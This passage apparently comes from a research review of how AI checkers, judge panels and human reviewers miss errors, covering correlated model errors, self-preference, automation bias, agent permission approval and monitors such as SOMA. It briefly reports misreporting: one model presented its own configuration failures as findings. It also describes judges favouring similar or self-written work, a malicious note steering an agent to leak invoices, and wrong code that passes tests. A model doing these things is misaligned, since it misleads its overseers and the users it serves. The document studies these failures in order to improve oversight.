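Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. When two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

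Shared mistakes matter for checkers that solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A checker that gets half of the problems wrong would accept 5% of wrong answers if its mistakes matched the generator's 10% of the time, and 30% at the 60% match rate on Helm. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this effect because there are so few wrong answers to choose from.

Kim and colleagues also examined what made two models' errors alike. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by about 8. Agreement was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while the same difference in accuracy added about 13. So a checker from another company helps, but two strong models may still share many errors.

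Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, counts only agreement beyond that:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 76%, their CAPA is about 0.31. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

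Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Some of that is legitimate, because a capable judge will resemble other capable models. But the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

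Both studies found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this similarity. When the key is wrong, two models that both find the right answer will seem to share an error, and this happens more often with strong models. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

### Panels of judges

Developers sometimes take the majority verdict of a panel of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether the first implies or contradicts the second. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

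To find out how much information the panel contained, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above about 2.6.

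Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the real panel was right 72.0% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap, even when they used the correct answers.

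*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found a similar problem with 15 models on legal questions. When *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared the models that had missed a question, they had chosen the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote couldn't identify which:

| Test | Majority of the panel | Best single model |
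|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main dataset (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second dataset (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing between two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Panels are still more useful than these comparisons suggest. A developer without labelled data doesn't know which model is best. On Kohli's main dataset, the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge chosen at random by 4.5 points. A panel's verdict is also more likely to be right when all its judges agree. The nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them, though independent judges who all agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would have produced far fewer errors but left two-thirds of the questions undecided.

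Some of the shared errors Kohli counted may also be reasonable disagreements. A third of the questions came from those the annotators disagreed on most, where a judge is marked wrong for siding with a large minority. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap, but this measure can miss questions that are easy for people but hard for models. None of the nine judges is among today's strongest models.

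Other panels had similar correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were worth 3.51 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping data, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so combining correlated judges can improve on the best one.

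### Models that judge their own work

A model that checks its own answers is the extreme case of a checker that is similar to the generator. If the model made a mistake because it misunderstands a concept, it will probably apply the same misunderstanding when it checks.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often models apply a concept the same way when generating an output and when checking it. They asked ten models to produce something with a given property, then asked each model whether its own output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. The models often chose a different answer. The study used 12 kinds of test covering 491 concepts.

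A developer might expect more consistent models to be safer, because they would review answers by the same standards they used to write them. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this on a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. They compared how often each model repeated the mistakes with how consistent it was on the same medical concepts, adjusting for its score on ordinary medical questions.

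The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. According to the fitted relationship, a consistency score 0.2 higher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This fits the idea that a consistent model's review shares the flaws of its answer.

But the evidence for that explanation is weak. The pattern appeared only across models, so it rests on ten cases. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (*p* = 0.66). Much of the link also came from one test, in which the model wrote an answer with an incomplete justification and then judged it.

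Models that approve answers too readily could also explain part of the result. Most of the tests count a model as consistent when it approves its own output, so a model that approves nearly everything will look consistent regardless of what it understands. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency. Under either explanation, a model's agreement with itself is not evidence that its answers are right.

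Models may also favour their own work over better work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so the preference can't be explained by their output being better. The finding doesn't show whether the models recognised their own style or failed to see what made the human work better.

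The second explanation would cover an error from an earlier round of the same project. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer that interpreted the missing answers the same way would mistake the error for a good result.

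A more capable checker may be no less biased towards its own output. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more capable ones did not favour their own output less, and sometimes favoured it more.

### Choosing a different kind of checker

The obvious remedy is a second checker whose errors differ from the first one's. If the two have false acceptance rates of *α*₁ and *α*₂, and the correlation between their verdicts on wrong answers is *ρ*, the share of errors that pass both is:

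*α*₁*α*₂ + *ρ*√(*α*₁(1 − *α*₁)*α*₂(1 − *α*₂))

*SynthAVE* provides plausible values for *ρ*. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Those figures cover all of the judges' errors and not only false acceptances, so the following table is a rough guide. It assumes that the first checker catches 70% of errors:

| Second checker | Errors it catches alone | Correlation with the first | Errors that pass both |
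|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 30% |
| Same model family | 70% | 0.53 | 20% |
| Different model family | 70% | 0.34 | 16% |
| Unrelated method | 70% | 0 | 9% |
| Weaker unrelated method | 50% | 0 | 15% |

A second checker from a different model family is worth having, but it provides less than half the improvement that an independent one would. As the last row shows, an unrelated check that catches only half of all errors is slightly more useful here than a model from another family that catches 70%, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would pick the wrong checker.

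A second checker that differs from the first only in its prompt or training seed adds less than a different model does. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. It also found that changing the family, prompt style or seed did not remove the shared errors.

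Results on model family aren't entirely consistent. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model repeated fewer than a tenth of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors, while Kim and colleagues report 42–60%. However, Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right. Tan and colleagues also allowed free-text answers, which leave more ways to be wrong. A second model can therefore catch most of the first one's errors and still tend to repeat the same wrong answer when it also gets a question wrong.

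Giving the second checker new evidence should help more than using a different model, because a checker that runs the code or opens the original document can discover something that neither model knew. Han recommends outside sources and tools for this reason, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends tying answers to source material instead of seeking consensus. Neither work measured how far such a check lowers the correlation.

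Giving the second checker a tool doesn't guarantee its independence either. If a model misreads a specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Two models from different companies may both search the web and rely on the same mistaken page. The second checker needs its own source of information, which may mean having a person write the tests or giving the two models different documents.

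A different method can help even when the model stays the same. For instance, the model that Nie and colleagues tested caught more invalid proofs when it searched small parts of a proof for errors than when it voted repeatedly on the whole proof.

A developer can compare possible second checkers by testing them on errors that the first one passed. Suppose the first checker passes 60 of 200 known errors. If a strong language model catches 25 of those 60 and a simple software test catches 35, the software test is probably the better addition, even if it catches fewer of the original 200. With only 60 cases, that difference could be chance, so the developer would want to test more errors before deciding. The developer should also run both candidates on right answers that the first checker accepted, because a second checker that rejected everything would catch all 60 errors.

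## What happens when the checker is a person?

A developer who wants a second checker whose blind spots differ from a language model's might choose a person. Psychologists have measured people's reasoning failures, so predicting what a human reviewer will miss doesn't require an analogy between minds and models. But in most reasoning experiments the tempting wrong answer comes from the person's own intuition, while a reviewer gets it from a machine, often with a fluent explanation.

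### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The study included three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. In each trial, one person attempted one question from a seven-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most participants could choose to consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants typed their own final answers.

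In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant:

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI ready to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI ready to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

These figures include the nearly half of questions on which people never opened the assistant. When they did consult it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

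People with the assistant were also more confident, averaging 77.0% against 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every question, people were about equally confident whether the assistant was right or wrong. That confidence, like a strong feeling of rightness, probably gave them little reason to recheck the wrong answers.

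People followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three experiments, which included a group that was less trusting because of rewards and feedback. In the rest of the pooled cases, people rejected the wrong advice and either found the right answer (19.7%) or still got the question wrong (7.1%).

Neither figure measures how many people surrendered. Someone who checked the advice carefully and missed the error counts the same as someone who never checked. Many people would also have given the same wrong answer without the assistant. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, discusses a cleaner measure that counts only cases where a person starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one.

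The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. If all of it came from the 53% of questions on which people consulted the assistant, wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 27 points. This assumes they would otherwise have done as well as people without AI.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The accuracy figures with AI cover people who consulted the assistant at least twice, and the last column covers everyone who consulted it:

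| Condition | Right without AI | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 74.6% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 72.3% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 80.0% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made people less accurate, but whether it made them follow wrong advice more often is unclear. The rates in the table are similar with and without time pressure, while the pooled analysis implies that rushed people followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. That analysis also shows that rushed people who rejected wrong advice usually failed to find the right answer.

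Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. People rejected 42.3% of wrong advice instead of 20.0%, and rejected less of the right advice (7.8% instead of 12.4%). Their *d*′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not merely more suspicious. Even so, frequent users who received wrong advice did much worse than people working alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

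Across the three experiments, when the assistant was wrong, a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about four times the odds of accepting its answer rather than correcting it.

### When is it reasonable to trust the AI?

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Their participants had no warning that the assistant would be wrong half the time, and many may have known that ChatGPT usually solves short puzzles.

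Suppose that the AI is right with probability *q*. If people behaved as they did in the first experiment, their average accuracy with access to it would be:

accuracy = 71.0%×*q* + 31.5%×(1 − *q*)

People's average score with the AI exceeds the 45.8% they scored alone whenever *q*, the AI's accuracy, is above about 0.36. With an AI that is right half the time, the average is 51%, so access to this deliberately unreliable assistant helped slightly. With one that is right 95% of the time, the average is 69%, while someone who copied every answer would score 95%. A person who can't tell when the AI is wrong should therefore follow it whenever it is more accurate than they are.

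That reasoning works for someone who wants an answer, but not for a checker. A reviewer who accepts everything adds time and catches no errors. Whether a real check is worthwhile depends on how rare errors are. If a careful check catches half of them, the number of checks per error caught is:

| AI's error rate | Checks per error caught |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 5% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 400 |

By the same reasoning as for random audits, a one-minute check at a 5% error rate is worthwhile only if a missed error would create more than 40 minutes of work. Skipping the check could be sensible for a restaurant suggestion but reckless for a command that deletes a database. Reviewers can also have reason to check less than the organisation needs, because they do the checking while someone else may suffer the error.

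Experiments tend to use far less reliable AI than people use in practice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when they were paid for accuracy, but the AI in the study was almost always wrong.

### Doctors reviewing AI advice

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the best-known medical example before 2025, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. When radiologists saw wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

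Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

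Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3% (an adjusted difference of 14 points). Nobody worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, so the average difference probably understates the effect on those who did.

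Experience may offer more protection than training. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely indicated an aneurysm. The table shows how many of 30 readings in each group correctly rated a falsely marked scan as unremarkable:

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
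|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 |

With so few readers in each group, personal differences could explain part of the pattern.

Some professionals are warier of AI than of their colleagues. In breast screening, two readers often examine the same images. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who saw an AI's opinion with those who saw another person's. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI gave the first opinion (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

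Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias in real workplaces. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies showing the bias used online workers with no stake or expertise in the task. Among studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. The Pakistani trial used expert participants, but its patients were fictional.

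Experts can also make the opposite mistake of distrusting and overriding automated advice. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, is strongest among highly trained experts. Medical Economics reports research in which adding a human check lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people.

### Approving an agent's actions

When an AI agent asks permission to run a command, a person has to judge one small step, often in the middle of other work. To measure how well people make these decisions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it.

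The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the automatic checker's rate stayed about the same.

Anthropic's published totals also show how much a person would add as a second checker:

| | Person rejected | Person approved |
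|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automatic checker blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% with the checker alone to 89.6%. The testers' misses weren't independent of the checker's, even though the checker was a language model. Some commands may simply have looked less dangerous than others.

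The study supported a product decision that Anthropic wanted to make. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users often skip the check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that asks for no permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request didn't make the effect on the files clear.

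Constant approval can also mislead systems that learn from users' past decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may keep approving out of habit or fatigue rather than because they trust the agent more.

### Showing what an action would do

A harmless-looking request can complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a reviewer who sees only the final request cannot spot the violation.

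Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
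| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information made reviewers more discerning and more cautious, but they took twice as long. From the first interface to the last, *d*′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and the criterion moved towards rejection. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Stating the consequence made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

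### Asking less often

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight. Microsoft has argued that agents should ask people only about high-impact or uncertain actions. Asking less often should save time, but it may not improve each decision.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance:

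| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some and sent the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules decided when to ask | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model in the second group triggered a human check on all seven unrequested actions. It cut the number of requests by 44%, yet people blocked no more of those actions. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to build up, so fewer requests could still help over a whole working day.

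The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome a call to confirm a flight.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on one-off decisions in which this kind of intervention reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But three interventions intended to force reflection failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence.

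*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. They switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both rates are far below those in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but answering before seeing the advice may not be the reason. The task was different, and no participants saw the advice first.

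In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 US doctors diagnosed cases better when they answered before or after seeing the analysis of an assistant based on GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders could be chance, but seeing the analysis first was significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI's advice was generally good, and the trial didn't isolate the cases where it was wrong, which is where answering first should help most.

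When the doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the AI assistant, which then tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% when the AI had. A developer who wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the person's answer from the AI as well.

### Feedback and planted errors

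Rewards with feedback have the strongest numerical support of these remedies, but immediate feedback requires someone to know the right answer. In real work, a reviewer may learn about a missed error months later or never. Planted, or seeded, errors could provide some of that feedback. The organisation inserts known mistakes into the reviewer's queue and reveals them after each verdict. It also makes sure they can't cause harm, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of the request.

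Anthropic planted one command per tester to measure performance, not to improve it. Planting commands repeatedly might keep reviewers alert by breaking up long runs of harmless requests, but that is a hypothesis, and Shaw and Nave tested feedback only together with payment.

Planted errors can help estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. Suppose an organisation plants 20 errors among an AI's answers, and the reviewer catches 15 of them along with 6 real ones. The catch rate is about 75%, so there were probably about 6 / 0.75 = 8 real errors, and the reviewer missed about 2. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 51% to 91%, which would put the number of real errors between about 7 and 12. This method will underestimate the number of real errors if the planted ones are easier to spot, as they may well be when a strong generator's mistakes look plausible.

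## Where does the comparison with human reasoning break down?

Findings about people apply directly to human reviewers, but an AI checker avoids some human failures and adds others. Several of the biases Kraishan measured ran opposite to the human ones, and psychologists still dispute whether some answers require deliberation. Differences in memory, effort, speed and training matter more here, because they change which errors a checker is likely to miss.

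### Starting without the first answer

People can't forget their own answer before they check it. In the bat-and-ball experiments, people who had worked out the wrong prices themselves were much worse at checking them than people who had been given the same wrong prices. A developer can avoid this problem by giving an AI checker the task and the answer in a new conversation, without the reasoning behind the answer. This should weaken the prediction that a model will overlook its own mistakes, although the model still has the same training and may miss the same kinds of mistakes.

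Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested the idea on software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, from written specifications, and wrote its own tests for them. Other checkers then wrote tests in new conversations. To compare the tests, the researchers ran them on correct versions of the services into which they had put 46 small faults, one at a time:

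| Who wrote the tests | What the checker had | Faults caught | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, while building | Specification, sample tests, its own code | 85.1% | None |
| Sonnet, new conversation | Specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Sonnet, new conversation | Specification and code | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Sonnet, new conversation | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 126,000 |
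| GPT-5.5, new conversation | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 70,000 |

In the preregistered comparison, Sonnet's most thorough new check did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties. Seeing some altered programs that its first tests had missed gave it extra help. But the version that read only the specification still caught more faults than the builder's tests without that help.

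The new conversation seems to have helped the model find other cases. The builder had handled the subtle cases properly but hadn't written tests for some of them. All of its final programs were correct, so it had no wrong answers to favor, and the result isn't direct evidence that a new conversation removes a model's preference for its own answer.

GPT-5.5 added little, even though it came from another company. But it used just over half as many tokens as Sonnet's most thorough check, and the study compared only one pair of models, so the result is weak evidence about whether using a different model helps in general.

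The new checks could also block correct programs, because a program had to pass every test, including any that were wrong. After correcting a bug in their own software, Sion and April found that Sonnet's most thorough check would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, even though less than 1% of its tests were wrong. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about half the time.

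### Effort as a cost and effort as a setting

Cognitive miserliness depends on people finding it hard work to think, whereas an AI model's effort depends on its training and the limits a developer sets. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, human testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, while the automatic checker's rejection rate stayed about the same. The human findings are therefore a poor reason to expect an AI checker to check its hundredth case less carefully out of fatigue or boredom.

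A model can still stop too soon. Kraishan's models often used far fewer tokens than their limit allowed, and developers can train a model to reason more briefly. But some reasoning models keep rechecking an answer they have already confirmed. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that used an average of 2,277 tokens on school-level arithmetic problems. Cutting that by 42% left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 95.5% compared with 95.2%.

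Raising a model's effort setting doesn't guarantee a better check. *VerifierBench*, which asks models to write checking programs, compared GPT-6 Astra at low and high effort in two agent frameworks. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, high effort raised the score by 0.5 points in one framework and lowered it by 1.3 in the other.

Those small changes are the net result of larger gains and losses. High effort helped on tasks that involved changing code but hurt on tasks where the checker had to examine the state of a system, such as a customer's bookings. On each of 127 tasks, the model could run programs at most 20 times while writing a checker. High effort raised the number of attempts that used all 20 runs from 4 to 77 in one framework and from 21 to 98 in the other. Some of these attempts had no runs left to test the finished checker. A person who tries harder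 can also run out of time, but a developer can raise the model's limit or reserve some runs for the final test.

### A slow generator and a fast monitor

In the default-interventionist model, a fast process answers and a slow one corrects it. In SOMA, the slow process is the generator. A reasoning model works through a problem while Jev, the fast model that returns a probability without writing any text, monitors it:

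1. After about every 256 tokens, the reasoning model pauses at the end of a line.
2. Jev reads the task and the reasoning so far. It then gives the probability *p* that a description fits, such as that the model has noticed missing information but is still trying to give a definite answer.
3. A controller updates a running score, *S*, which starts at 0 and can't fall below it.
4. When *S* first rises above 0, the controller inserts a reminder and resets *S*.
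5. If *S* then reaches a threshold, the controller ends the reasoning and steers the model to a final answer or a refusal. If *S* falls back to 0, the controller waits for the next sign of trouble.

The rule for updating the score is:

*S* ← max(0, *S* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)))

A probability above 0.5 raises the score and one below 0.5 lowers it. The next table shows an invented example with a threshold of 4, which is the one that Qian and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B on questions with no answer:

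| Pause | *p* | Score | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.41 | Inserts a reminder and resets the score to 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | Waits |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.98 | Waits |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.18 | Waits |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.38 | Ends the reasoning |

On ordinary problems, where the aim was to stop needless rechecking, SOMA cut reasoning tokens by 36% in Qwen3-8B and 16% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Accuracy rose slightly, from 91.0% to 91.3% and from 84.4% to 84.8%, respectively. These reductions don't count the calls to Jev at every pause.

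On questions that lacked necessary information or contradicted themselves, the right response was to decline:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with SOMA | 87.2% | 8.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B with SOMA | 59.4% | 4.8% |

The gain for Qwen3-8B looks like a change in criterion, since the model became more willing to decline but no better at telling which questions had answers. If declining counts as a rejection, *d*′ is about 2.5 with and without SOMA, while *c* rises from about −0.7 to −0.1. For the Llama model, *d*′ rose slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.9. Another method, which trains a probe on each model's internal activity, did slightly better than SOMA overall on Qwen3-8B, declining 86.5% of the unanswerable questions and 5.0% of the answerable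 ones.

Reminders alone hardly changed how often the models declined to answer. In one case, Qwen3-8B detected at once that a question was incomplete, but it made an assumption and answered anyway after 6,148 tokens. With SOMA, it declined after 1,392 tokens. The slow process had detected the problem but failed to act on it, and the override came from a fast monitor.

SOMA therefore weakens the prediction that errors come from the fast part of a system and corrections from the slow part. It fits better with research on the feeling of rightness, a quick signal that affects whether slow thinking continues. Qian and colleagues modelled SOMA partly on that research. SOMA may also share a weakness with that feeling, because Jev looks for visible signs of trouble rather than checking whether the answer is right. It may miss a wrong argument that proceeds without hesitation. The experiments covered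 only two small models, mostly on mathematics and science.

### Tests and proofs

Belief bias can occur only in a checker that responds to how believable an answer is. A program that compares two numbers or runs a test doesn't respond to believability, so a fluent explanation can't change its result. It can still apply the wrong rule every time.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the checkers that developers use to train language models. When a rule-based program accepts an answer in mathematics, the answer is right at least 99% of the time. But these programs reject 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% on general science questions. For instance, they may not recognise that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal. Software tests tend instead to accept wrong code, because they miss any error that no test covers. In one study, an automated search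 found fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

A mathematical proof covers every case its statement describes, not just a sample of inputs. For software, the statement is that the program meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do. A proof checker can confirm this, but it can't confirm that the specification describes what the user wanted. A program can therefore pass the check and still do the wrong thing because the mistake is in the specification.

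*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The most important part of a Dafny specification is usually the postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only a result of at least 0. A program that always returns 0 will pass. Without a postcondition, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the program finishes, but it has nothing to check the result against.

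The researchers reproduced a published method with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote 1,640 programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The verifier accepted the program | 99.1% of all programs |
| The program had any postcondition | 5.3% of accepted programs |
| A postcondition used a definition from the separate specification | 1.9% of accepted programs |
| The program passed an extended set of ordinary tests | 77.4% of all programs |

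The verifier rejected only 15 programs, but 370 failed the extended tests, so it accepted at least 355 programs that failed. If the tests were right, its false acceptance rate was at least 95.9%.

A postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate definition, so the 1.9% figure is not the share of meaningful proofs. The stronger evidence is that 94.7% of accepted programs had no postcondition. Even that may reflect the method more than the model, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition either.

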